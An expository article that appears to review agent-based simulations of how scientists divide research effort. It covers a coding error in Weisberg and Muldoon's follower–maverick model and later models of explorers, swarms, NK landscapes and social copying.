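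Mavericks avoid marked squares, and more followers leave more marks, so some of the squares missing from the mavericks' total are probably ones that the followers had already found. The decline in that total therefore doesn't necessarily mean that followers obstruct mavericks.

The counts also would not show whether mavericks led followers to the hills sooner without changing how much the followers covered in the end. Alexander and colleagues took the counts after 1,000 steps, but 100 followers working alone make no measurable progress after the first 200. Weisberg and Muldoon's claim was about how much a community achieves, though, and the separate counts are the best available evidence on that.

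### A replication that kept the fault

Three years later, Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto published matching figures, which seem at first to vindicate the original model. Their version ran in FreePascal, a general-purpose programming language, while the 2009 program ran in NetLogo, a package for agent-based simulations. They were following Muldoon's 2007 suggestion that modellers can guard against hidden software faults by running the same simulation in several languages.

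Whether such a test can detect an error depends on where the error came in. A modeller starts with an idea of how followers behave, states it as a rule, and translates the rule into code, which the software then executes. Running the same instructions in a second language checks only the execution. Here the software executed the code correctly, but the code did not match the printed rule. Any program that correctly implements "at least as good" will send an isolated follower back and forth between two squares. To catch this kind of error, somebody has to write a new program from the printed description or compare the description with the code line by line.

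Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto did compare them, and they noticed the discrepancy. They deliberately kept the faulty version for the replication and then tried two repairs:

- **Strictly better.** The follower moves to a marked square only if it is better than its own, as the 2009 paper says.
- **Never back to its own squares.** The follower may move to a marked square that is equally good or better, but not to one it has already visited itself.

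They prefer the second repair on the grounds that a scientist may have good reasons to take up a colleague's approach that is no better than their own, but no good reason to return to one they know has failed. The colleague's approach may suit the scientist's laboratory, for example, or the two may want to collaborate.

They estimated that the first repair made followers about 10 times more efficient and the second about 15 times. These factors can't apply to coverage at every group size, because the original 400 followers covered 17% of the significant approaches, and ten times that would exceed 100%. Between the 2009 figures and those of Alexander and colleagues, who used the first repair, coverage rose by a factor of about 11 for ten followers (from 0.65% to 7.2%) but only about three for a hundred (from 7% to 23%).

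In mixed communities of 400, the choice of follower rule made a real difference to coverage when mavericks were at most 15% of the total. Above that share, the difference shrank as the proportion of mavericks rose. Followers with the first repair did well on the total number of approaches visited, including worthless ones, regardless of how many mavericks there were. If mavericks are expensive, communities with few of them are the most worth studying, and the original error distorted the results most in those communities.

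### Do the two analyses conflict?

The two teams agree about the loop, and both find that mavericks cover more of the landscape than followers with the corrected code, but they disagree about lone searchers. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto report that the corrected followers outperform lone searchers, and conclude that learning from others can be better than working alone. In the simulations by Alexander and colleagues, 100 lone searchers cover almost three times as much as 100 followers.

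The most likely explanation is that Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto corrected the rule for followers but not the one for lone searchers. At every run length they tested, their lone searchers reached about the same coverage as those in the 2009 model, which would be very unlikely without the same long delays on flat ground. The corrected followers were therefore competing with searchers who mostly stood still. On this point, the results of Alexander and colleagues are more trustworthy because they corrected both rules.

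The other disagreement, over whether mavericks open up paths for followers, is only about interpretation, because Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto's community-wide figures are compatible with the separate counts.

But their second repair might give mavericks more of a role. Under the strictly-better rule, a follower on flat ground ignores a maverick's trail until it leads uphill. If followers may also move to equally good squares that somebody else has marked, they can follow a maverick across flat ground to the foot of a hill. Alexander and colleagues did not test such followers. A simple experiment would be to count the two types separately under the second repair, which might support a limited version of the stimulation claim.

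### Herding, and the absence of a reply

Before anyone had published the errors, Weisberg drew a lesson for science funding from the followers getting stuck. *Modeling herding behavior and its risks* (2013) uses a landscape and agents that Weisberg describes as identical to those of 2009, and interprets the followers' failure as herding, in which researchers crowd together on safe topics. Weisberg then tried two ways to stop the herding.

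One change let followers see further. When 150 followers could see 20 squares in every direction, about 12% of the map, their coverage rose from about 10% to 40%. The other change let followers take risks. It was inspired by CREATIV, a scheme at the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research. CREATIV set aside $24 million of the agency's $5.5 billion budget for risky proposals, which programme officers could fund without the usual review. In the simulation, followers had a small chance in each cycle of jumping two squares in the most promising direction. A 2% chance doubled the coverage of 200 followers from 10% to 20%, but a 10% chance raised it only to 24%. Weisberg concluded that such incentives help a little but that herding is extremely hard to break.

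A simpler explanation is that the coding error trapped many followers who were not in a herd, since the loop catches followers with nobody near them. An occasional jump would free them, which could explain why a 2% chance of jumping helped so much and a higher chance added so little. With the error corrected, followers do better without any jumps. A group of 200 covers 29% after 200 steps, even though they see only the squares next to them. Correcting one symbol therefore helped the followers more than the simulated funding scheme did. These simulations are poor evidence of herding in real science, or of how much schemes like CREATIV can achieve, though herding may well be a serious problem.

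Weisberg and Muldoon shared their code with both teams and answered questions from Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, but neither Weisberg nor Muldoon seems to have published a reply to the criticism. Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, describes the model without mentioning the errors, though the page is undated and may predate their discovery. Checking the programs again would probably mean asking their authors for the code, because an online catalogue of simulation models has no working link to the code of either Weisberg and Muldoon or Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto.

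Other researchers still cite the 2009 paper for its original conclusion. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity*, written in 2023 or later, cites it together with Pöyhönen's article for the finding that a diversity of learning strategies tends to benefit science. The 2009 simulations don't support that claim, though Pöyhönen's article supports a qualified version of it, using different search rules and harder landscapes.

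## Other search rules: explorers, extractors and swarms

A modeller could give simulated scientists many rules besides those for followers and mavericks. Thoma kept the two-hilled map of 2009 but replaced both rules with a new pair, and found that mixed groups often do better than groups of either type alone. This result is probably the strongest surviving case for mixing strategies on a smooth landscape. Alexander and colleagues also tried a new rule on the same map, but used it to show how well a group can do when all its members search the same way.

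### Two objections to the original rules

One of Thoma's objections is that followers waste moves repeating others' work. Real scientists would have no motive to do this, because they can read their neighbours' results. A modeller could answer this objection by giving repeated work some value, since it helps to catch errors. Thoma preferred to change the search rule, which left more of the original model intact.

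The other objection is that agents see only the eight squares around them and move one square at a time. These limits might be reasonable if each square stood for a broad area of research, but the squares must stand for quite small variations, because a single scientist exhausts one in a cycle. Thoma suggests reading a cycle as about two months. The 200 cycles in which 400 mavericks covered 90% of the significant approaches would then take 33 years, a plausible lifetime for a specialised field. But scientists would also know nothing about work two steps away, which they could be doing themselves within four months. In the model, somebody like Hicks might come across an early paper by Keynes on a shared topic and never hear of the *General Theory*.

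Both objections apply to the 2009 rules even with the code corrected.

### Explorers and extractors

Thoma's **explorers** seek approaches far from others' work, while **extractors** seek new approaches close to others' best work. Neither type repeats an approach someone else has taken if a new one is within reach.

An explorer first checks whether anyone else has visited the squares around it. If nobody has, it climbs like a lone searcher, turning only after a step downhill. If others have, it moves to the unvisited neighbouring square that is farthest from the closest square that others have visited.

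An extractor makes the same check. If nobody else has been nearby, it moves to a random unvisited neighbouring square. If others have, it finds the most significant square they visited and moves to the unvisited square closest to it. Both types break ties at random, and both move to a random neighbouring square if none is unvisited.

Thoma illustrates the rules with an agent in the middle of a three-by-three grid. Other scientists have visited the four squares with numbers, and nobody has visited the four with question marks.

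| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | ? | ? | 0.2 |
| **Middle** | ? | agent | 0.1 |
| **Bottom** | 0.1 | ? | 0 |

The agent's choice depends on two distances, measured in squares:

| Unvisited square | Distance to the closest visited square | Distance to the best visited square (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 2 |
| Top middle | 1 | 1 |
| Middle left | 1 | 2.2 |
| Bottom middle | 1 | 2.2 |

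An explorer picks the square with the largest number in the first column of distances, so it moves to the top left. An extractor picks the square with the smallest number in the second column, so it moves to the top middle, next to the 0.2. In the same position, a follower would move onto the 0.2 itself if its current square were worth less, and a maverick that had not just gone downhill would move to one of the four unvisited squares at random.

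Each of the new rules leaves out something important. Once others have been nearby, the explorer ignores significance, and it would still go to the top left if the 0.2 were a 0.9. The extractor never compares its own square with the last one, so it wanders at random on a hillside that nobody else has visited. It depends entirely on other people's results to find its way up.

### When agents move one step at a time

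In the main simulations, Thoma varied the share of explorers in groups of 40 scientists and ran each setting 50 times. Thoma measured success by the share of total significance found.

With one-step moves, groups of explorers did best for most of the run. After 50 rounds they had found 15% of the significance, compared with 8% for an even mix of explorers and extractors. An earlier draft, Thoma's *Explorers, Extractors, and the Benefits of Diversity in Science* (2013), gives fuller figures: groups of extractors had found only 1.4% by round 50, and by round 150 the explorers had found 67%, the even mix 60% and the extractors 30%. By round 300 the mix had overtaken the explorers, but only by 91% to 90%.

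Unlike the followers in the 2009 model, neither explorers nor extractors get stuck permanently. All groups of 40 or more found nearly everything within 500 rounds, so a group's composition mainly affected its speed. When agents move one step at a time, adding extractors to a group of explorers does not speed up the search.

### When agents can see and move further

Thoma then extended the rules from neighbouring squares to all squares within a given range. An agent with a range of 10 knows what others have found up to ten squares away and can jump that far in one round. A circle of that radius covers about 3% of the map, so the agent's view is still narrow.

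The table shows which share of explorers did best in the draft's simulations, and how much of the total significance that group had found.

| Range | After 50 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 150 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 100% explorers, found 15% | 100% explorers, found 47% | 100% explorers, found 67% |
| 2 | 100% explorers, found 14% | 70% explorers, found 46% | 70% explorers, found 74% |
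| 3 | 80% explorers, found 15% | 50% explorers, found 52% | 30% explorers, found 83% |
| 5 | 30% explorers, found 21% | 30% explorers, found 64% | 20% explorers, found 89% |
| 10 | 50% explorers, found 43% | 30% explorers, found 77% | 30% explorers, found 94% |
| Whole map | 50% explorers, found 36% | 40% explorers, found 54% | 70% explorers, found 63% |

From a range of 3 upwards, some mixed group beat both uniform groups at every point Thoma checked. The exact proportions mean little, because many mixes performed almost equally well and results varied a lot between runs. At a range of 10, performance rose steeply as the first few members of the minority type joined the group, then hardly changed over a wide span of proportions. Under these rules, a community would gain much more from having both types than from fine-tuning the ratio.

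Range 10 is the clearest case. These are the average shares of significance found, with standard deviations in percentage points:

| | All extractors | 40% explorers | All explorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 50 rounds | 25% (8.3) | 42% (4.8) | 20% (1.7) |
| After 100 rounds | 64% (12.0) | 77% (3.9) | 39% (2.1) |
| After 150 rounds | 85% (12.5) | 93% (3.1) | 58% (2.4) |

The mix beats the extractors by only 8 points after 150 rounds, but it is also much more reliable. The all-extractor groups averaged 85% with a standard deviation of 12.5 points, so many of them must have fallen well short of that average. Adding explorers cut the standard deviation to 3.1 points, probably because an all-extractor group can't do much until one of its members happens to find a hill, and explorers make finding one depend less on luck.

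The comparison with the extractors is more informative than the one with the all-explorer groups, which are a weaker baseline than they seem. If 40 agents visit a new square on every move, they cover 2,000 of the 10,201 squares (19.6%) in 50 rounds, 39.2% in 100 and 58.8% in 150. These percentages are almost identical to the shares of significance that the explorers found, so the explorers did no better than if they had worked through the map in an arbitrary order. At a range of 10, somebody else's work is nearly always within reach, so explorers almost never use the part of their rule that makes them climb.

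In Thoma's model, a jump of ten squares takes one round, the same as a single step, although Thoma accepts that real scientists need time to learn new tools. Leaving out that time probably explains part of the general speed-up at longer ranges, but it doesn't explain why mixed groups gain the most, because explorers and extractors jump equally far.

### Why extractors need to see what explorers find

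At a range of 10, explorers in mixed groups are briefly more successful than extractors, because they find the hills first. The extractors then jump to the most significant squares that anyone has found and fill in the hills from the middle outwards. Their activity also pushes the explorers towards ground that nobody has covered. Thoma set out to model this division of labour.

With one-step moves, very few extractors reach the tops of the hills. The 2013 draft attributes this to the explorers' trails. Explorers often walk in long straight lines, and an extractor that avoids visited squares can't step across them, so the trails block its way. If the trails were the whole explanation, the result would be an artefact of the two-dimensional map, because an extractor could get around a trail in a space with many dimensions.

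Thoma later tested this by allowing fenced-in extractors to jump over trails, and the mix still gave no benefit. The published paper therefore puts more weight on what extractors know. An extractor that sees only its immediate neighbours can't tell which trail leads to a hill, and a successful explorer would have to pass right beside it to help it.

Thoma always changed the ranges of sight and movement together, and suggests separating them in future work. The jumping test is some evidence that movement alone is not enough. A test of extractors that see ten squares but move only one would be more useful, because real scientists can usually hear about a distant result much more easily than they can retrain to work on it.

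### When everyone can see everything

With unlimited range, mixed groups still did best, but all groups were slower than at a range of 10. After 300 rounds, the best mix (90% explorers) had found 79% of the significance, and a group of only extractors had found 55%.

Thoma's explanation is that extractors who know about the whole map all go to the same place. Once somebody finds an approach on the higher hill that beats everything on the lower one, every extractor works as close to it as possible, leaving the lower hill until later. At a range of 10, some extractors are too far away to learn of the better approach, so they stay on the lower hill and work through it.

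The slowdown is less certain. As Thoma describes them for this case, both rules send agents almost exclusively to unvisited squares. Forty agents who did that would cover the entire map in about 255 rounds, yet even the best mix had missed a fifth of the significance after 300. Many of their moves must have gone to squares already visited, and Thoma doesn't explain why. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto showed that small details of a movement rule can change the results of these simulations a lot, so the code for unlimited range is worth checking before relying on these figures. The idea that extractors crowd around the best find doesn't depend on the figures, because it follows directly from the rule.

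### Who would want to be an explorer?

Thoma also recorded how much each type found per move, crediting the significance of an approach to whichever type visited it first. In mixed groups with a range of 10, extractors were more than four times as productive as explorers. At shorter ranges, the explorers held their lead for longer. With a range of 3, they were still ahead after 50 rounds, and with one-step moves they generally outperformed the extractors.

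Under the conditions in which a mix of explorers and extractors helps most, explorers find much less significance on average than extractors do, and Thoma considers their strategy riskier as well. If scientists could choose their type and cared only about significance, they would presumably all become extractors, and the community would lose the benefit of the mix.

Thoma infers that explorers need some other reward, much as Kitcher and Strevens had argued that the pursuit of credit draws scientists to less promising projects. Such rewards exist. Funders often ask for novelty, the European Research Council deliberately supports high-risk "frontier research", and fame tends to go to people who come up with something very new. Some people also enjoy exploring. On this view, a bonus for novelty rewards people for exploratory work that benefits everyone else, even though novelty doesn't make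 a finding more significant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* describes a similar problem in a model by Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016). When scientists in that model explore only as much as suits them individually, they leave exploration to others and the community does too little of it.

The fourfold gap measures only personal output, so it greatly understates what explorers contribute. After 50 rounds, 40 extractors had found 25% of the significance, or about 0.6 percentage points each. A group of the same size with 16 explorers had found 42%. Replacing an extractor with an explorer therefore raised the group's total by about 1.1 points on average, even though extractors made most of the finds. By round 150 the advantage was smaller, because the all-extractor groups were catching up. A funder who judged researchers in this community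 by their own discoveries would cut the explorers and slow the whole group's progress.

This argument for special rewards assumes that real communities resemble Thoma's medium-range groups and have too few explorers. The share of explorers is an input to the model, so the model can't show whether existing rewards for novelty are too small, about right or too large.

### Swarms, or spreading out with a single rule

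Alexander and colleagues took their new rule from biologists' models of bird flocks and schools of fish. Their swarm scientists look at where their colleagues are now and which way they are heading, but not at where they have been. This keeps each scientist's work similar to, but not the same as, that of their neighbours.

Each agent has two circular zones around it, a zone of repulsion and a zone of orientation. In each step it does the following:

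1. If it is on a hill, it has a small chance of guessing the direction of the nearest peak. If it does, it turns that way and takes a step.
2. Otherwise, if somebody is in front of it in the zone of repulsion, it swerves away from the closest such agent, turning right if that agent is ahead on the left and left if it is ahead on the right.
3. If nobody is that close but there are agents in the zone of orientation, it turns to match their average direction.
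4. It takes a step forward.

Agents in a *flocking* swarm tend to travel together because their zone of orientation is wider than their zone of repulsion, while those in a *repulsing* swarm have a wider zone of repulsion and swerve apart before they can align. At each step, an agent had a 3% chance of guessing the way to the peak in the flocking swarm and a 1.5% chance in the repulsing one. Alexander and colleagues call this clairvoyance, and it represents the intuition of scientists like Newton or Einstein. The insight doesn't last, because the agent soon adjusts to its neighbours again.

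Every swarm found both peaks. The table compares them with the corrected lone searchers.

| | Flocking swarm | Repulsing swarm | Lone searchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean steps to find both peaks, 10 agents | 167 | 151 | 107 |
| Mean steps to find both peaks, 100 agents | 64 | 41 | 42 |
| Mean steps to find both peaks, 200 agents | 45 | 32 | 33 |
| Coverage after 200 steps, 100 agents | 81% | 86% | 67% |
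| Coverage after 500 steps, 100 agents | 98% | 99% | 74% |

Alexander and colleagues write that swarms of more than about 30 agents find the peaks faster than mavericks and followers do. Their figures support this for the repulsing swarm but not for the flocking swarm. With 100 agents, the repulsing swarm took 41 steps, mavericks took 54, and the flocking swarm took 64.

Alexander and colleagues warn that comparing the swarms' higher coverage with that of the older rules is probably not meaningful. Lone searchers, followers and mavericks stay on a peak once they find it, while swarm scientists never stop moving. A fair test would need a version of the older rules in which agents leave a peak after visiting it. The times to find the peaks can still be compared, since they depend only on the first arrivals.

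Keeping a distance from colleagues spreads the repulsing swarm out well, but on this map the swarm finds the peaks no faster than lone searchers who wander independently. With 100 or 200 agents the difference is a single step, and with 10 agents the lone searchers are much faster. They manage this without the occasional hints about the direction of the peak that swarm scientists receive.

The swarm results therefore support the view that a mix of strategies is unnecessary. A group in which everyone follows the same rule can find both hills in every run and then cover nearly all the significant ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that swarm scientists resemble Thoma's extractors, since both do work that is similar to that of others but distinct from it. The main difference is that extractors seek the best past result, while swarm scientists respond to their neighbours' current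 positions, whether or not those neighbours have found anything.

### What a strategy mix needs in order to help

Thoma compared mixed groups only with groups made up entirely of explorers or entirely of extractors. The comparison left out swarms, lone searchers who can jump ten squares, and groups whose members all switch between exploring and extracting as the situation changes. Rogier De Langhe (2014), whom Thoma cites, modelled scientists who each weigh the advantages and drawbacks of exploring against those of exploiting existing theories, and found that this one adaptive rule kept the diversity of theories at the right level. So the first condition for needing a mix of strategies is that individuals can't easily change their habits, because otherwise a single flexible rule might achieve the same result.

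The second condition is that the people who develop ideas hear about distant results and can move towards them. On Thoma's map this requires a range of about three squares, but nobody knows how many squares a real scientist can cross. Zhang, Liu and Xia (2023), in *Scientists' bounded mobility on the epistemic landscape*, mapped the papers of 180,339 computer scientists by similarity of content and found that most moves from one paper to the next were short, with a few longer ones. This is evidence of how far scientists move, but they may well know about a much wider area. If the extractors know about every result, however, they may all crowd around the best one.

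A mix also needs followers who build on an earlier success, as extractors do, instead of retracing it. Retracing could become useful if results were unreliable and needed checking. Kiel's (2023) master's thesis, *The Importance of Replication In Uncertain Epistemic Landscapes*, extends Thoma's model to include mistaken results. Kiel found that a community of mostly followers with a few replicators did well, and that mavericks helped only when scientists were *inflexible*. This is nearly the reverse of Thoma's condition, so the effect of flexibility seems to depend on what else is in the model.

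Finally, good approaches have to lie close together. An extractor works next to the best known result on the assumption that nearby approaches are also valuable, which is nearly always true on smooth hills. Thoma got the same results with three or four hills instead of two, but did not test a landscape where a small change can ruin a good approach.

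## How the shape of the landscape decides whether copying helps

Real research is often less orderly than the smooth hills on which Thoma's extractors do well. A statistical method may be excellent with one kind of data and useless with another, so a scientist who borrows it from a successful colleague can end up worse off. A **rugged landscape** has many local peaks because the value of one part of an approach depends on its other parts. Modellers who simulate copying on such landscapes have reached quite different conclusions, partly because some have agents copy a single component of a colleague's approach while others have them copy the whole approach.

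### Components that depend on each other

The usual way to build a rugged landscape is the NK model, which Stuart Kauffman and other theoretical biologists developed in the late 1980s to study how genes jointly produce fitness. An approach in this model is a list of N yes-or-no choices. Each choice contributes a value between 0 and 1, which depends on the choice itself and on K of the others. The score of the approach is the average contribution:

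score = (f<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub> + … + f<sub>N</sub>) ÷ N

Modellers usually draw the possible contributions at random before a run starts.

In an invented example with N = 3 and K = 1, a psychologist studying pretend play can watch children at home or in a laboratory, take notes or record video, and analyse the material by interpretation or with statistics. The value of the setting depends on the recording method, the value of the recording method on the analysis, and the value of the analysis on the setting.

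| Setting | Recording | Analysis | Setting adds | Recording adds | Analysis adds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Notes | Interpretation | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Home | Notes | Statistics | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Home | Video | Interpretation | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | **0.6** |
| Home | Video | Statistics | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Laboratory | Notes | Interpretation | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
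| Laboratory | Notes | Statistics | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Laboratory | Video | Interpretation | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Laboratory | Video | Statistics | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | **0.8** |

Two approaches are neighbours if they differ in one choice, so each has three neighbours. The two approaches in bold are peaks. A psychologist who interprets home videos (0.6) can't improve by changing only one choice, although laboratory videos with statistics would score 0.8.

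Suppose this psychologist has a colleague who analyses home videos statistically and scores 0.5. The colleague moves the study into a laboratory, and their score rises to 0.8. The psychologist copies the move, but their score falls from 0.6 to 0.4, because interpretation adds 0.8 at home but only 0.1 in the laboratory. Copying the colleague's whole approach would have raised the psychologist's score to 0.8.

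The larger K is, the more rugged the landscape. With K = 0, a researcher can improve each choice separately, and there is only one peak. With K = N − 1, changing one choice alters every contribution, so the scores of neighbouring approaches are unrelated. An approach is then a peak if it outscores all N of its neighbours, which has a probability of 1 in N + 1. With 20 choices, about 50,000 of the roughly one million approaches are peaks.

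By the same formula, each added choice, or dimension, makes any given approach less likely to be a peak, as Fisher expected. But it also doubles the number of approaches, so the number of peaks on a landscape this random still grows, as Weisberg and Muldoon supposed.

### Copying one change at a time

Alexander and colleagues used the NK model to represent a scientist's beliefs. Each of the N choices is whether to accept or reject a proposition, which can be about anything from high theory to a detail of laboratory technique. A lone agent starts with random beliefs, tries reversing one at each step, and keeps the change if its total score rises. In the version with social learning, whenever a change improves one agent's score, all the others adopt it without checking whether it helps them.

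They tried this on two kinds of landscape. On the first, the contributions were random. On the second they were correlated: each belief contributed the share of beliefs in its vicinity, itself included, that had the same value. An accepted proposition with one accepted and one rejected neighbour, for example, contributed two thirds. These are the results for 96 propositions:

| | K = 2 | K = 8 | K = 24 |
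|---|---|---|---|
| Random values: final score alone | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Random values: final score with copying | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Correlated values: final score alone | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Correlated values: final score with copying | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Correlated values: steps needed alone | 994 | 995 | 928 |
| Correlated values: steps needed with copying | 508 | 253 | 198 |

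Copying barely changed the final score when values were random, but when they were correlated and K = 8, it reduced the time needed by about three quarters. Alexander and colleagues conclude that social learning can be useful or harmful depending on the shape of the landscape, which nobody knows in advance. They allow that scientists may have hints. For instance, learning from others will probably help if a problem splits into subproblems or needs skills that no one person has.

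The contrast between the two landscapes is less clear than it seems. At K = 8, copying raised the final score by nearly the same amount on both, 0.02 on the random landscape and 0.03 on the correlated one. Copying saved a lot of time on the correlated landscape, but Alexander and colleagues don't report times for the random one, so we can't tell whether it saved time there too.

When K = 0, there is no interdependence, so a change that helps one agent can't harm another, and copying must speed up the search. Yet the final scores with and without copying are almost identical (0.67 and 0.66). At the top of the landscape, each proposition contributes the larger of two random numbers, which is two thirds on average, so even the lone agents had reached the top by the end.

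Copying a change can still do harm, as the example of the psychologist shows, when people copy one component and don't check the result. But scientists can also copy an entire approach, or first ask whether a new method suits their data.

### Does a research topic have one best answer?

Pöyhönen raises a more basic objection to using NK landscapes in this debate. Modellers normally use them to represent the search for a solution to one problem, where a higher point is a better solution. On an epistemic landscape, the points are different approaches that complement one another. The highest point is the most productive way to advance the topic at the moment, but it doesn't make the other approaches unnecessary.

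The difference affects what counts as success. If every synthetic biologist took up the same kind of computational modelling because it was currently the most fruitful approach, the community would score perfectly on time to find the peak. But it would have no division of labour, and its success would probably be short-lived.

This is a good reason not to treat Alexander and colleagues' scores and times as measures of how a whole field performs. However, some research does resemble a single problem. A team trying to prove one theorem or develop a vaccine against one virus may need only one approach that works. The objection also concerns only what the points and scores mean. Pöyhönen agrees that the parts of an approach depend on each other, and therefore considers rugged landscapes more realistic than smooth ones.

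### The broadcasting model

Pöyhönen's own model keeps the 101-by-101 grid from 2009 but changes the rest. Its 50 agents can all see how significant everyone else's current approach is, as if they had read each other's papers, but they still have to move one square at a time to reach another agent's approach.

An agent continues in the same direction as long as its significance doesn't fall. When it does fall, the agent works out how much it would gain per step by walking to each of its colleagues:

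gain per step = (colleague's significance − own significance) ÷ distance

If the largest of these gains exceeds the agent's personal threshold, the agent moves toward the corresponding colleague. Otherwise it climbs to a higher neighbouring square, or stops if there is none.

*Social learners* have a threshold of about 1 and *individual learners* a threshold of about 100. The highest peak has a significance of 1,000, so an agent on flat ground would gain 50 per step by moving towards a colleague on that peak 20 squares away. A social learner would make the move, but an individual learner would do so only if the colleague were less than 10 squares away.

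Approaches also yield less as agents work on them. At each step, an agent extracts a fixed fraction of the significance left in its square, and the square's height drops by the amount extracted. In the main simulations the fraction is 1%, so one agent needs roughly 500 steps to exhaust a square almost completely. Pöyhönen measures performance by the total significance the community has extracted, so a crowd on a single peak soon gets diminishing returns.

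Pöyhönen made the landscape rugged by scattering small bumps over it. These represent dead ends, poor approaches that no small change can improve. The table shows the share of all significance that each community had extracted after 400 steps. The mixed community here had thresholds spread evenly between 1 and 100.

| Landscape and fraction extracted per step | Individual learners | Social learners | Mixed thresholds |
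|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, 1% | 40.5% | 40.1% | 41.1% |
| Smooth, 10% | 93.4% | 89.7% | 93.9% |
| 200 bumps, 0.1% | 0.9% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| 200 bumps, 1% | 7.4% | 14.6% | 12.8% |
| 200 bumps, 10% | 41.1% | 34.0% | 44.5% |

On the smooth landscape, it hardly matters whether agents learn individually or from each other. Individual learners spread over both hills and work on them in parallel. Social learners take slightly longer because they gather on one hill and exhaust it before looking for the other.

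The bumps hurt everyone, but at an extraction rate of 1% they hurt individual learners most, because these learners get stuck on local peaks. In this model, copying helps social learners get past those peaks, because a distant colleague's success gives them a reason to cross lower ground, which a learner who only moves uphill would never do.

Once social learners have all gathered on one hill of the rugged landscape and exhausted it, none of them knows where the other hill is, and the bumps make it hard to find. They often failed to discover it within 1,000 steps. Replacing 10 of the 50 social learners with individual learners largely solved this problem, because at least one of the ten usually stayed on the other hill and could later guide the rest there. Communities with 10–20% individual learners did best overall. With a larger share, too many agents got stuck.

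The benefit became clear only after about 500 steps, when the first hill was running out. At step 400, as the table shows, social learners alone were still ahead of the community with evenly spread thresholds at the 1% rate.

These results mostly support Pöyhönen's conclusion that social learning and a mix of strategies pay only when problems are difficult enough, with some qualifications:

- When agents exhaust approaches quickly, social learners do worse than individual learners even on the rugged landscape. A few people who happen to find the hills can then finish the work alone.
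- If the landscape is extremely rugged, no community gets far, and success is mostly luck.
- On a smooth landscape, a mix can still help if exploring is costly, as in Pöyhönen's test of the 2009 model. With a delay of ten steps for entering an unexplored square, an even mix of followers and mavericks reached significant ground faster than mavericks alone. Lone searchers with the corrected code were slightly better partners for the followers than mavericks were.

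This is better evidence for a strategy mix than the 2009 model provided, because the mixed community beat both uniform communities it was compared with. But those two were extremes, and the main results don't include a community in which everyone has a threshold of, say, 20. Such a community might find both hills as reliably as the mix does.

### Copying someone better instead of the best

Social learners in the broadcasting model herd because they all head for whoever offers the largest gain. A different copying rule might prevent this even in a group with no individual learners. Wu (2024) tested such a rule on NK landscapes in *Better than best*.

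The starting point was a simulation by David Lazer and Allan Friedman (2007), in which agents in a network see only their neighbours' solutions. When agents learn from others, they copy the best neighbour's solution in full if it beats their own. Otherwise they try changing one component and keep the change if it helps. Communities with few connections learned more slowly than densely connected ones but ended up with better solutions. In a dense network, everyone soon copies the same early success and stops exploring alternatives that might have led to something better.

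Copying in full removes the danger that the psychologist ran into. Each copier gets exactly the colleague's score, so nobody is ever worse off, but the community may settle on a mediocre peak.

In one community, Wu kept Lazer and Friedman's rule, under which agents copied their *best* neighbour. In the other, agents copied a randomly chosen neighbour who was doing *better* than they were. Both communities had 100 agents and the same starting solutions, networks and landscapes of 20 components. Wu varied both K and the density of the network, as well as how often agents copied, from every round to every fifth round, and ran each combination 1,000 times.

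The "best" community was ahead at first and agreed on a solution sooner, but the "better" community ended with a higher score in more than 74% of all combinations, including every one where agents copied less often than every round. Its final score also stayed high in dense networks, while the "best" community's score dropped considerably. This makes the "better" rule more practical than Lazer and Friedman's result, since it is hard to stop scientists from reading one another's papers.

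Wu explains the exceptions with an example of five solutions, A to E, in ascending order of quality. Agents start with A, B and C. Those who work on B can discover D by making small changes, and those who work on C can discover E in the same way. The "best" community moves to C straight away and in time finds E. The "better" community splits between B and C. If the agents on B find D first, the agents on C may switch to D before they discover E. If agents work independently for a few rounds between copying, both groups have time to finish exploring.

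People have to stay with an approach that looks second-best long enough to find out where it leads, so a community needs more than different approaches at the start.

Wu's result supports a spread of effort but not a mix of strategies, as Wu also points out, because all agents in the winning community follow the same rule. When Wu combined the rules, with 40% of agents copying any better neighbour, the mixed community finished above the "best" community and below the "better" one. Within the mixed community, the agents who copied the best neighbour scored higher than the others early on and the same at the end. They benefited from the other agents' slower search, much as Thoma's extractors benefit from explorers.

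Pöyhönen's herding problem might have a similar solution. If social learners chose at random among all the colleagues who exceeded their threshold, some might stay on each hill even without individual learners. Testing this rule on Pöyhönen's landscape would help show whether hard problems require a mix of individual and social learners.

Other work reaches conclusions similar to Wu's. According to *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), Barkoczi and Galesic showed that the effect of network density depends on how agents copy, and Bernstein, Shore and Lazer found that intermittent communication can work better than constant communication because it restores independent exploration. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on networks, concludes that groups do best when the network and the copying rule have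 opposite effects. In a network that spreads information quickly, for example, following the crowd works better than following the best member because it preserves more variety.

### Checking whether a borrowed practice fits

Researchers can also borrow part of an approach after considering whether it fits, which is more realistic than copying one component blindly or copying everything. Two papers from September 2026 study this on NK landscapes, with firms instead of scientists. In both, a firm improves its own set-up one decision at a time and looks to others only when it gets stuck. It then borrows either from an individual firm or from a catalogue of practices that several leading firms share, and it either adopts what it finds blindly or checks the fit first.

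Almirall and Tucci (2026), in *From Individual to Social Imitation*, found that blind copying from the catalogue never outperformed copying from an individual firm. A practice can be common among successful firms and still not suit another firm that adopts it. Firms that checked whether a practice suited them did better than blind copiers, and their advantage grew as decisions became more interdependent. This suggests that social learning may have done poorly in the simulations by Alexander and colleagues in large part because the agents didn't check what they copied.

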